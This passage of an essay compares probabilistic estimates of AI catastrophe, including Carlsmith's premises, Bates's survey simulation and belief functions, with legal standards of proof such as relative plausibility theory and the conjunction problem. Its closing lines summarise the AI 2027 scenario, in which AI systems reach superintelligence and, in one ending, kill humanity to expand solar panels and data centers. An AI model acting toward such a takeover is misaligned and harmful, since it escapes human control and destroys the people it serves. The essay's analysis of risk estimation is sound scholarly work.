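| 24 steps at 99% | 76% | 78.6% | 99% |

Kyburg (1997), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, gives a short proof of the lower limit that assumes nothing about independence. His lottery paradox shows that the limit can be reached. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one guaranteed winner, each ticket is 99.9 percent likely to lose, but the probability that they all lose is zero. Someone who accepted every claim that was 99.9 percent likely would accept 1,000 claims that cannot all be true.

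The same limit applies to the conclusions of arguments. In *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences* (1975), Adams and Levine define a claim's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. They state that in a valid argument, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are, the conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If two premises are 95 and 90 percent likely, the conclusion is therefore at least 85 percent likely. It could be much more likely, because it may be true by a route the argument omits even when a premise is false. The probability that all the steps are true is at most that of the least likely step, but this limit applies to the probability of catastrophe only if catastrophe cannot happen without that step.

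The rule is of little use for arguments whose steps have middling probabilities. The doubts Carlsmith attached to his six premises in 2021 add up to 215 percent, so the lower limit is zero. The upper limit can be more useful to a skeptic, because if catastrophe requires a step with only a 2 percent chance, the risk is at most 2 percent, however the steps are related.

Whether a forecaster can treat a likely step as certain depends on the stakes. Kyburg gives the example of a person who faces only decisions in which the possible losses and gains differ by a factor of three at most. That person can treat a claim that is 75 percent likely as certain, because no available bet would make it worth acting as if the claim were false. Catastrophe is far worse than the burden of most precautions, so a 25 percent doubt about a step that keeps people safe is much too large to ignore.

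### The mean and the median of a product

A forecaster may prefer to give a range for each conditional probability. If five steps each have a conditional probability between 80 and 95 percent, their product is between 33 and 77 percent. It reaches those extremes only if every step is at the same end of its range. Many analysts therefore also say how likely each value in a range is, which gives a probability distribution for the product.

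Suppose a forecaster thinks each step of a two-step argument is equally likely to have a probability of 10 percent or 90 percent, and that knowing the right probability for one step wouldn't help determine the other. The four combinations are then equally likely, and their products are 81, 9, 9 and 1 percent. The median product is 9 percent, but the mean is 25 percent because the 81 percent case pulls it up.

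Someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs the mean, because it reflects how often catastrophe would happen. In 400 situations like this, 100 for each combination, catastrophe would happen about 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100 times, or one time in four. The median is 9 percent, which means only that the risk is as likely to be 9 percent or less as it is to be 9 percent or more.

Multiplying the average for each step, 50 percent by 50 percent, also gives 25 percent, so unrelated uncertainties about the steps do not change the mean of the product. If one hidden fact determines whether both probabilities should be 90 percent or both 10 percent, the mean rises to 41 percent. Multiplying the averages then gives too low a figure, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the two kinds of world.

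### Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's model

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates (who posts online as Froolow), was an entry in the Future Fund's 2022 essay contest on AI risk. Bates argued that people who multiply a single estimate for each step overlook how likely it is that at least one step has a very low probability.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that AGI had been invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the pooled answers gave an 18.7 percent risk from out-of-control AI. When Bates asked for that risk directly, the pooled answer was 23.2 percent.

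Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why humans see no alien civilizations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another for the second, and so on, and multiplies them. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. In about half of the simulated worlds the risk was under 3 percent, while in about 5 percent of them it was 50 percent or more. As a summary, Bates gave 1.6 percent, the geometric mean of the odds. (A geometric mean multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root.)

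The results are low because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a low answer at another. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent does not change the result.

The main criticism of *Dissolving AI Risk* is that 1.6 percent cannot be the overall probability of catastrophe. One reader pointed out in the forum discussion that, by Bates's own figures, 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds have a risk above 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent, to the overall risk. The ordinary mean of the simulations was 9.65 percent. Another commenter, who worked for the foundation behind the prizes, imagined a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, with a chance of winning that is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. The mean chance is 25 percent, which makes the bet worth taking. Someone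 who used the geometric mean of the odds would get about 9 percent and wrongly turn the bet down.

Bates replied that geometric means are a reasonable way to pool forecasts, and that no single summary can replace the distribution. Bates gave the example of a house with a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that the risk is 50 percent if an electrician named Smith did the wiring and 1 percent if someone else did. Finding out who did the wiring is now very valuable, because the owner should sell or rewire if it was Smith and do almost nothing if it wasn't. This is a good reason to look at the distribution, but an owner who has to buy insurance before finding out should still use 10 percent.

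The spread in the survey answers also may not represent different possible worlds. It comes from disagreement among 42 people, some of whom may be wrong. The simulation mixes one person's answer to the first question with someone else's answer to the second, which removes any tendency for the same people to be worried at every step. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. Another reader expected the same procedure to give a much higher risk if the list contained requirements for survival instead of for catastrophe. That happens in the two-step example, where the median risk is 91 percent instead of 9 if survival requires both steps and nothing else.

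### One list of claims, scored twice

Liron Shapira, the podcast host who debated Adelstein, has listed eleven claims, at least one of which a person must accept to reject his view that AI is likely to doom humanity. They include that AGI isn't coming soon, that AI won't try to conquer the universe, and that researchers can align superintelligence. In 2025 one blogger gave each claim a probability and got a 30.6 percent chance of doom. The blogger thought this far too high and multiplied it by three further factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters expected a much lower risk, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. That left 2.76 percent. (The author later reported the two figures as 37.5 and 3.38 percent.)

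In 2026 the same author published a new estimate of 17.42 percent. The probabilities for the claims had changed a little. Rapid progress had made the author more confident of AGI by 2040, but a series of alarming AI incidents short of catastrophe had made it seem more likely that people would notice a dangerous system in time. Together, the claims now gave 42.2 percent. The adjustment changed more. The author dropped the factors for past predictions and for insiders, and replaced the factor for superforecasters with a weighted average that gave 60 percent weight to their forecast of 0.88 percent and 40 percent to the author's own 42.2 percent.

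| Risk from the eleven claims | With the 2025 adjustment | With the 2026 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 30.6% (2025) | 2.8% | 12.8% |
| 42.2% (2026) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

If the author had updated the claims but kept the old adjustment, the result would have risen by about one percentage point. Most of the rise therefore came from how the author combined a personal estimate with other people's. The author calls the 60 percent weight largely arbitrary, and a weight of 80 percent would have given a result of 9.1 percent.

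Both adjustments also have technical faults. The author called the three factors Bayes factors, which measure the strength of evidence, but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, not probabilities. Applied to the odds, the three factors would have reduced 30.6 percent to 3.8 percent. The 0.88 percent forecast was for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, a different event from the doom the author was estimating.

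### Network models and sensitivity analysis

A Bayesian network makes choices of this kind easier to inspect. It is a diagram with a point for each event and arrows showing which events affect which others. Each event has a table giving its probability for each combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. A single chain of arrows gives the product of the step probabilities. A second arrow into "catastrophe" can represent a route that the chain left out, and a point with arrows to several steps can represent a hidden cause they share.

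Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If we start with Carlsmith's 2021 figures and vary the probability of the alignment premise across the range his reviewers gave, the product ranges from 0.01 to 10.3 percent. Varying the incentives premise in the same way gives a range of only 1.3 to 5.8 percent. Research that reduced disagreement about alignment would therefore narrow the range of the product more than research that reduced disagreement about incentives.

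Building a network by hand takes a long time, so AMTAIR, a prototype, uses language models to turn written arguments about AI risk into networks. It first extracts the claims and the links between them, and a person can correct these before it adds probabilities. It can miss connections that a human reader would see immediately. For example, it may read a sentence saying that current methods might achieve alignment but that economic pressure makes technical solutions insufficient, and record separate claims about alignment and economics with no link between them. Sometimes such a failure shows that the original author never made the connection clear.

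Standard networks also do not allow loops, so they cannot directly show an accident leading to regulation that then changes the chance of another accident. AMTAIR's developer has proposed testing the system on contradictory, circular and deliberately misleading texts, but describes validation as future work. Sensitivity analysis is also limited, because it only varies the inputs within the structure someone has chosen. When one analyst changed a model so that catastrophe and a solution to alignment could come in either order, a change that varying the original inputs would not have suggested, the estimated risk fell by about a third.

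### The case against publishing a number

Some critics think the estimates are too poorly grounded for any of this to help. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is past frequencies, which insurers use for car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The, third is personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, even after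 months of trying to persuade one another.

A good track record does not solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of how well someone judges very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common scoring method, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

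They also object on the political ground that a government should be able to justify a restriction to the people it burdens, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough to justify one. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase it. The reader would also check that a policy helps if the risk is high. Others answer that words such as "negligible" are rough probabilities too, and that people interpret them very differently. Numbers can be useful even without a clear set of similar cases. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. By February 11 they had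 raised it to 70 percent, while some commentators still said there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. But this example does not show that anyone can forecast extinction, since the question resolved within months, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of nearer events, including AI milestones.

A more theoretical objection is that unprecedented catastrophes have no canonical probability, meaning one on which all reasonable scientific approaches would converge given the evidence. Tracking an asteroid brings different initial estimates of its impact risk together, even if nobody has seen one that size hit the Earth. But two theories of AI may predict the same events until the catastrophe itself. If one theory puts the risk at 80 percent and the other at 2 percent, a person who finds them equally plausible will estimate 41 percent, and another uneventful year that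 both theories predicted won't change that estimate. Some evidence may even widen the disagreement. If a new model finds thousands of software flaws, supporters of one theory may see a dangerous capability, while supporters of the other see a tool for defense.

Defenders reply that the theories differ on much more than the final outcome, because they rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can test now. Similarly, a species that had never seen an asteroid impact could use physics to predict one. The objection therefore shows only that some evidence cannot settle the dispute. The objection's proponents suggest that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs that would count for or against each theory. This would help even people who think the probability is well defined.

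### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, 2026) proposes expressing uncertainty with more than one number. Suppose a person has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A single probability, perhaps the 1/3 suggested by the three visible sides, does not show how much of the die is unseen.

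For AI, Lohn would have experts divide 100 percent among certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and Plausibility is the first and third together. He calculates probability as the first share divided by the sum of the first two. On that formula, an expert who says 25 percent could have split the total 25, 75 and 0, or 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6. An expert with the first split claims to know a lot, while one with the second has hardly any evidence either way.

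This could explain some large disagreements. In one study, a group worried about AI put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25 percent and a group of skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it, though he does not say that they do. The study also found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many logical steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were useful.

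Lohn's tools are belief functions, which Clermont used for standards of proof, and they come with several rules for combining experts. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. The result depends on what they mean by the rest:

| What the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
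| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the experts contradict each other in 29 percent of the combinations. Dempster's rule discards those combinations and rescales the rest, while Yager's counts them as ignorance. Both rules assume the experts are independent, so neither would be appropriate if the experts had read the same articles. Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming, and accepts that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

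The gap between Belief and Plausibility can be very wide in a long argument. If six steps rest on independent evidence and each has a Belief of 40 percent and a Plausibility of 90 percent, the whole argument has a Belief of 0.4 percent and a Plausibility of 53 percent. That range may accurately describe what people know, but a government still has to decide what to do. It can start by estimating how high the risk would have to be to justify a particular precaution. If that threshold is 5 percent and every defensible estimate is between 6 and 60 percent, it can take the precaution without settling on one estimate. If the estimates run from 1 to 30 percent, it needs better evidence or a reason to favor one part of the range.

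## Comparing whole accounts: relative plausibility theory

A jury has to return a verdict even when nobody can put a reliable probability on the plaintiff's claim. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors manage this by comparing the two sides' explanations of what happened and choosing the better one. They call this account of legal proof relative plausibility theory, and offer it mainly as a description of American trials. (Their "plausibility" is unrelated to the measure of that name that Lohn applies to AI risk.)

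### How the comparison works

Pardo (2026) restates the theory in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*. American trials are adversarial, so the parties gather the evidence and decide what to argue about. Each side normally offers its own explanation of the disputed events, and jurors may construct a different one but don't have to. Under the preponderance standard, the party with the burden of proof wins if its explanation is better than the competing ones. A better explanation covers more of the evidence, is coherent, fits what people know about the world, and needs fewer unlikely assumptions.

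In an invented case, a woman says that a driver ran a red light while using his phone, knocked her down and broke her wrist. The driver says that his light was green and that she had broken the wrist a week earlier. Phone records show that he sent a message in the same minute as the collision. An X-ray from that evening shows what looks like a fresh fracture. A neighbor remembers seeing a bandage on the same wrist some days before the collision.

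Her account explains the message and the X-ray, and his use of the phone would explain why he missed the light. The bandage is harder for her to explain, but she can say she had sprained the wrist. His account explains the bandage, but he has to suppose that the message did not distract him and that a week-old break looked new on the X-ray. His account also fits badly with general knowledge, because few people leave a broken wrist untreated for a week. Jurors who reason this way should find for her, and they don't have to put a probability on either account.

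Under a higher standard of proof, an explanation must be better than its rival by a wider margin. If the state prosecuted the driver over the same collision, his explanation could raise a reasonable doubt by being plausible, even if the prosecution's was better. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that the best explanation of a crime can still fall short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Pardo answers that the law can adapt the idea by demanding more than the best explanation. He doubts that anyone could say exactly how much more. If a judge could measure whether the evidence met a precise threshold, the jury would have nothing left to do.

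The evidence that courts work this way is mixed. Pardo finds that when American judges decide whether a case is strong enough to go to a jury, they look at gaps in each side's explanation, conflicts with the evidence, and whether there is a plausible alternative. But under most jury instructions, jurors decide whether the plaintiff's claim is more probable than not, and only a few jurisdictions tell them to compare the strength of the two cases.

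### Both sides pay for detail

The conjunction problem arises because each added element can lower the probability of the plaintiff's claim. Allen and Pardo point out that the defendant's explanation usually has several parts too. In their view, jurors decide which explanation is better as a whole, then check that the plaintiff's explanation would, if true, establish every element of her claim. On this account, jurors don't multiply probabilities because they never assign one to each element.

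Suppose the jurors think it 60 percent likely that the driver was careless and 60 percent likely that the collision broke the woman's wrist, and the two questions are independent. Her account is then 36 percent likely, so she would lose if it had to be more likely than not. But the driver's account, that he was careful and the wrist was already broken, is only 16 percent likely. She would win if the jurors compared the two accounts, because hers is more than twice as probable.

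The result depends on how much the driver chooses to say:

| What the driver argues | Probability | More probable account |
|---|---|---|
| He was careful, and the wrist was already broken | 16% | Hers (36%) |
| He was careful, although the collision broke her wrist | 24% | Hers (36%) |
| He was careful (he takes no position on the wrist) | 40% | His |
| He was careful, or the wrist was already broken, or both | 64% | His |

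If the driver tells a full story, each detail makes it less probable, just as with the woman's account. If he only denies being careless, his account has fewer details to lower its probability. The argument in the last row covers every way he could escape liability, so comparing it with her account is the same as asking whether her claim is more likely than not. Allen and Pardo allow a party to argue alternatives like this, and when a defendant does so, the conjunction problem returns.

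They expect most defendants to offer a definite story, if only for tactical reasons. A bare denial also explains very little. "I was careful" does not account for the X-ray, so jurors may think it a poor explanation even though it is more probable than any longer story that includes it. The better explanation may therefore be less probable, which is a problem for anyone who wants the comparison to track the truth.

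### Cheng's ratio of probabilities

The law professor Edward Cheng proposed a version of the comparison in 2013 that uses probabilities openly. As Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, states the rule, the plaintiff wins if her account is more probable than the defendant's, given the evidence:

P(her account | evidence) ÷ P(his account | evidence) > 1

Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives a way to calculate this ratio. Start with how probable the two accounts were relative to each other before the evidence, then multiply by how much more strongly her account predicts each piece of evidence than his does. Suppose the jurors in the wrist case thought the two accounts equally likely at the start:

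| Evidence | Probability if her account is true | Probability if his account is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-looking fracture | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| Bandage some days before | 10% | 40% | ¼ |
| Message at the time of the collision | 30% | 6% | 5 |

If the three pieces of evidence are independent given either account, her account is now 7.5 times as probable as his (6 × ¼ × 5), so she wins under Cheng's rule. A court could set a higher standard by requiring a larger ratio, such as 9 to 1, in which case she would lose.

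The ratio does not show how probable her account is. If the two accounts are the only possibilities, hers is 88 percent likely. If there is only a 50 percent chance that one of them is true, hers is 44 percent likely, and she would lose under a rule that required more than 50 percent.

Cheng and Pardo co-wrote a 2015 article on the preponderance standard, so their positions are fairly similar. But Cheng's rule needs probabilities like those in the table, and Allen and Pardo object that the decision-maker in a real trial would be making such numbers up.

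### Forty percent against twenty

Allen and Pardo illustrate their theory with a case in which the plaintiff's account is 40 percent likely and the defendant's is 20 percent likely. They would find for the plaintiff, because her account is twice as likely. Pardo argues that the preponderance standard is supposed to divide the risk of error roughly equally between the parties, but that a 50 percent threshold makes the plaintiff bear the risk of every possibility nobody raised.

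Whether their rule leads to fewer mistakes depends on the remaining 40 percent. If the defendant would be liable in more than a quarter of those other possibilities, liability is more than 50 percent likely overall, and a verdict for the plaintiff is more likely to be correct. If the share is less than a quarter, a verdict for the defendant is more likely to be correct. A court can't tell which is true by comparing 40 with 20.

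Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, find the theory ambiguous and distinguish three readings. On the reading they call "anti-halfism", plausibility is simply probability, and Allen and Pardo reject only the 50 percent threshold. Their rule then gives different verdicts from the usual one only when jurors knowingly leave much of the probability unassigned to either party's account, and Schwartz and Sober doubt that this happens often. The parties may agree that there are only two possibilities, or the judge may tell jurors not to speculate about others. Jurors who considered only the two accounts would rescale probabilities of 40 and 20 percent to 67 and 33 percent. Research on how jurors build stories also suggests that they dislike large gaps and fill them by guessing.

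On a second reading, called "probabilistic holism", jurors judge how probable the whole account is without calculating a probability for each element. Few defenders of probability would disagree, since they never thought jurors did much arithmetic. If Allen and Pardo mean that a whole account has a probability but its elements don't, Schwartz and Sober cannot see why, because even a single element, such as negligence, can be a conjunction of smaller facts.

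The remaining reading is "total anti-probabilism", on which plausibility follows its own rules. Schwartz and Sober ask what those rules are, including whether "X and Y" can be more plausible than X alone. If it cannot, adding detail can never make an account more plausible, just as it can never make one more probable. If it can, the theory allows the mistake people make about Linda the bank teller. They say that without an answer, nobody can tell whether the theory escapes the conjunction problem.

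In a partial answer, Allen and Pardo accept that their method should not select an explanation that is less probable than its rival, and say that plausibility can serve as a "proxy" for probability. This is hard to reconcile with rejecting probability entirely. They still deny that the two are the same, because a juror cannot work out from the rules of probability how strongly an X-ray supports a claim, but can start by asking which account explains the X-ray better.

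### What "plausible" means

Another complaint is that Allen and Pardo never define their main term, plausibility. *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?* (Dahlman 2024) collects twelve meanings of "plausible" from writing about legal evidence. The word can mean that something is merely possible, more than 50 percent likely, or the most likely of the options considered, even if it is unlikely. It can also describe a first impression, formed before most of the evidence is in.

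Sometimes a "plausible explanation" is one that would lead us to expect the evidence. Suppose someone has killed a woman, and investigators find her husband's DNA on her clothes. His guilt is a plausible explanation in this sense. But we would also expect to find his DNA there if a stranger had killed her, so it does little to show which of them did it.

Dahlman gives an example of two scholars using "plausible" in different senses. Hylke Jellema imagined a murder on a small, unpopulated island. The suspect was there at the time but has a medical condition that makes him an unlikely killer. A thorough investigation then indicates that nobody else had the opportunity. Jellema objected that Allen's theory would acquit this man, because his guilt is implausible, though highly probable. Dahlman thinks Jellema used "implausible" to describe how the case looked at first, while Allen would judge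 plausibility after all the evidence was in and would convict.

Dahlman defines all twelve meanings of "plausibility" in terms of probability and concludes that the word adds only confusion. That confusion could lead to injustice if two courts apply different standards to similar cases without realizing it. In 2010, Allen had answered earlier critics by saying that plausibility "can exist happily as an undefined primitive".

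It is sometimes fine to leave a basic term undefined. Schwartz and Sober themselves say that geneticists and physicists use probability without reducing it to anything else. But probability has axioms that constrain the probabilities of related claims, even if people disagree about what a probability is. Allen and Pardo, by contrast, list explanatory virtues but give no rule for weighing them when, say, the simpler explanation covers less of the evidence.

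### Whether probability can do the same work

Di Bello is sympathetic to Allen and Pardo but thinks a well-formulated probabilistic standard can capture most of their insights. A court can judge the probability of a whole account and can compare two accounts. Jurors can use coherence and simplicity as shortcuts, much as people use everyday rules of thumb that usually agree with a full calculation.

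A probabilistic court doesn't have to consider every imaginable possibility either. People say that some ticket in a lottery is certain to win, ignoring the chance that a natural disaster will stop the draw. Similarly, the parties can agree to leave some issues out. The jury can then ask whether the plaintiff's account is more than 50 percent likely among the remaining possibilities. If her account is 40 percent likely on this measure, the alternatives still under consideration add up to 60 percent, and Di Bello would find for the defendant. Allen and Pardo can reach the opposite verdict because their other 60 percent can include possibilities that nobody raised.

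Judging the plaintiff's account as a whole does not make it any more probable. Suppose she has to establish two independent claims, each 50 percent likely before the trial, and the evidence raises each to 70 percent. Her whole account was 25 percent likely at the start and is now 49 percent likely. The jurors can estimate this directly instead of multiplying, but she still loses if they require more than 50 percent. Di Bello claims only that a probabilistic version of Allen and Pardo's solution to the conjunction problem will succeed or fail along with theirs, not that it succeeds.

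Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, goes further and argues that the two theories are compatible. On this view, relative plausibility theory describes what jurors are trying to do, and probability theory gives a consistent way of doing it. The relationship is like that between a computer program's task, such as sorting numbers, and a particular procedure for carrying it out.

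The argument relies on a result that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Suppose we represent degrees of plausibility by numbers and require that judgments respect logic, that the order in which jurors consider the evidence doesn't change the result, and that people with equivalent information reach the same answer. Cox showed that any such numbers can be rescaled to obey the rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two accounts is then the ratio of their probabilities after the evidence (their posterior odds), which is the ratio in Cheng's rule.

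Lazic also suggests ways to include the virtues of a good explanation in the calculation. A court can penalize an account for its complexity, such as one that needs six unconnected people to have committed a murder together. If important evidence is missing, such as the victim's body, the court can weaken the ratio by raising it to a power below 1. With a power of one half, evidence that favors guilt by 100 to 1 would favor it by only 10 to 1. Lazic offers these as possible methods and doesn't claim they are the best.

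His treatment of the conjunction problem is less convincing. For two independent elements, each 70 percent likely, Lazic multiplies the odds, 0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3, and gets about 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favor. This compares the 49 percent chance that both elements are true with the 9 percent chance that both are false. It leaves out the 42 percent chance that exactly one is false, even though she should lose if either is false. With four such elements, the same method gives odds of about 30 to 1 in her favor, while the probability that all four are true is 24 percent.

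Cox's result also applies only to people whose judgments meet its consistency conditions. Most of Irvine's mock jurors averaged the elements, which can make a conjunction seem more plausible than one of its parts. Lazic accepts this because the paper is about how jurors ought to reason.

Someone could also deny that every pair of accounts has a relative plausibility. In a well-known hypothetical, a bus hits someone, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus Company owns 70 percent of the buses in town. A Blue Bus probably did it, so if plausibility always agreed with probability, the victim should win a suit against the company. Pardo says there is too little information to decide the case either way. If he is right, two accounts can have different probabilities even though neither is the better explanation. This differs from Cheng's rule, but only where the evidence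 gives jurors almost nothing to explain.

### When every account is weak

Choosing the better of two explanations is hardest to defend when both are bad. In *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)*, a ship's owners sued their insurers after it sank. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, the 28-year-old ship went down in the Mediterranean in near perfect weather, with no other vessel in sight. A gap about two meters long and an inch wide had suddenly opened in the hull beside the engine room. The owners blamed a collision with an unidentified submarine. The main alternative was wear and tear, but nobody could show how it had made the hull give way.

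The trial judge thought the submarine explanation very improbable and wear and tear even less likely. He quoted Sherlock Holmes's maxim that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth, however improbable, and found for the owners. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, reversed the decision. Lord Brandon said the judge was wrong to think himself "compelled to choose between two theories". In his view, the judge should have considered a third possibility, that the evidence left the cause in doubt and the owners had therefore not proved their case.

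Holmes's maxim works only if the list of possibilities is complete. Suppose the submarine was 15 percent likely and wear and tear 5 percent (both figures are invented). The owners' explanation, the submarine, would then be three times as probable as its rival, but there would still be an 80 percent chance that something else had happened.

The legal scholar Ho Hock Lai cites *The Popi M* as a counterexample to relative plausibility theory. Allen and Pardo call the case "absurd" and treat it as an outlier. Their theory describes American trials, so an English decision cannot refute it, but American courts can also face two poor explanations. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, think Lord Brandon stated a general principle, that a judge must be satisfied that an event is "more likely to have occurred than not". They discuss a two-step method in which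 a judge first picks the best explanation and then checks whether it is good enough. This method deals with *The Popi M*, but its second step is the kind of absolute standard that the comparison was meant to replace.

### Percentages in the English family courts

English judges disagreed on the same issue in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died by strangulation. According to the ICLR law report, a local authority applied for care orders for five children after her death. The trial judge, Mr Justice Francis, put the chance of suicide at about 10 percent, and the chances of an accident and of a deliberate act by a family member at about 45 percent each. Suicide and accident together came to 55 percent, so he held that the local authority had not proved a deliberate act.

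In *A (Children)* (2018), usually called *Re A*, the Court of Appeal allowed the local authority's appeal, and Lady Justice King criticized the judge's approach as "pseudo-mathematical". Drawing on *The Popi M* and a later case, she said that a court should look at all the evidence, without using percentages, and ask whether the case for believing that an event happened is more compelling than the case for not believing it. The later case also includes the objection that nobody can properly say there is a 25 percent chance that something has happened, because it either has or hasn't.

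Hunt is a statistician, and Mostyn is a judge who had used percentages in an earlier case, *Re D*. They admit they are partly defending Mostyn's reasoning. They answer the objection about past events in the usual way, by treating probabilities as degrees of belief.

*Re D* gives a better reason for using numbers. The question was whether a mother had deliberately turned off the oxygen supply to her seriously ill daughter. A student nurse might have done it by accident, or the supply might never have been off. To illustrate the problem, Mostyn supposed a 55 percent chance that someone had turned it off and, if someone had, a 60 percent chance that it was the nurse and a 40 percent chance that it was the mother. The overall chances are then 45 percent that the supply was never off, 33 percent that the nurse turned it off and 22 percent that the mother did.

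The local authority's lawyer wanted the judge, Mostyn, to decide in stages. He would first find that someone had turned off the supply, treat this as certain, and then choose between the nurse and the mother. On his own figures, he would have found that the nurse did it, although this was only 33 percent likely. Nesson likewise recommends that juries treat their earlier findings as certain.

Hunt and Mostyn successfully defend the arithmetic in the girl's case. If suicide, accident and a deliberate act were the only possibilities and Francis's figures were right, a deliberate act was less likely than not. But the Court of Appeal also criticized Francis for failing to consider the girl's injuries together, as Child Protection Resource's *What do we mean by proving something 'on the balance of probabilities'?* reports. If the injuries pointed to a deliberate act more strongly in combination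 than separately, his figure of 45 percent was too low, and correct arithmetic could not fix that.

Lady Justice King's test is also closer to the 50 percent rule than to a comparison of two accounts, because the case for not believing in a deliberate act includes both accident and suicide. A judge who weighed the injuries together and thought a deliberate act only 45 percent likely would have to find it unproved under her test too.

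## What the courtroom rules say about AI catastrophe arguments

Legal scholars have argued for decades about how to decide a case built from uncertain parts, but almost nobody has applied their rules to AI catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), comes closest. Price notes that criminal courts put the heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. He argues that the enormous harm of wrongly dismissing a catastrophe should likewise lower the threshold for taking AI risk seriously. Price does not discuss the conjunction problem or relative plausibility theory, and no legal scholar seems to have applied either to AI. Doing so would go beyond anything their defenders have claimed, and some of them might object.

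### Two arguments of almost equal probability

Carlsmith's six premises, at 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, have a product of 5.1 percent. Compare them with an invented argument that has six independent steps at 60 percent each, for a product of 4.7 percent. Someone deciding how much to worry should treat the two almost identically, but one of the legal rules does not:

| Rule | Carlsmith's six premises | Six steps at 60% |
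|---|---|---|
| Every step must be above 50% | Fails (two steps are at 40%) | Passes |
| The product must be above 50% | Fails (5.1%) | Fails (4.7%) |
| The whole, judged directly, must be above 50% | Fails, if the judgment fits the steps | Fails, if the judgment fits the steps |
| The account must be better than its rival | Depends on the rival | Depends on the rival |

The each-element rule accepts the argument that is slightly less likely to be true. It would also reject an argument with five certain steps and one at 49 percent, even though that argument is more than ten times as likely to be true as the one it accepts. The rule therefore cannot be used to estimate risk, although it does show which steps are most in doubt.

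The result also depends on how someone divides the argument into steps. Suppose someone split the alignment premise into two claims, as Carlsmith's reviewer Ben Garfinkel did, and gave each about a 63 percent chance given everything before it. Together they would still have the 40 percent chance Carlsmith gave the original premise. Splitting the disempowerment premise in the same way would produce an eight-step argument that passes at every step but still has only a 5.1 percent chance overall. Merging two of the invented argument's steps would make that argument fail, because the merged step would have a 36 percent chance.

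Schwartz and Sober avoid this problem by treating proof of each element as necessary but not sufficient. Both arguments then fail, because neither is more likely than not as a whole. That is correct if the question is whether catastrophe is probable by either route, but a 5 percent chance may still be far too high to accept.

### Two accounts of the future

Relative plausibility theory, which Allen and Stein defend in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, requires at least two accounts to compare. Two publications from April 2025 come close to giving opposing accounts of AI.

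*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo and Lifland also reviewed Carlsmith's report. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. In one ending, the systems kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centers, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

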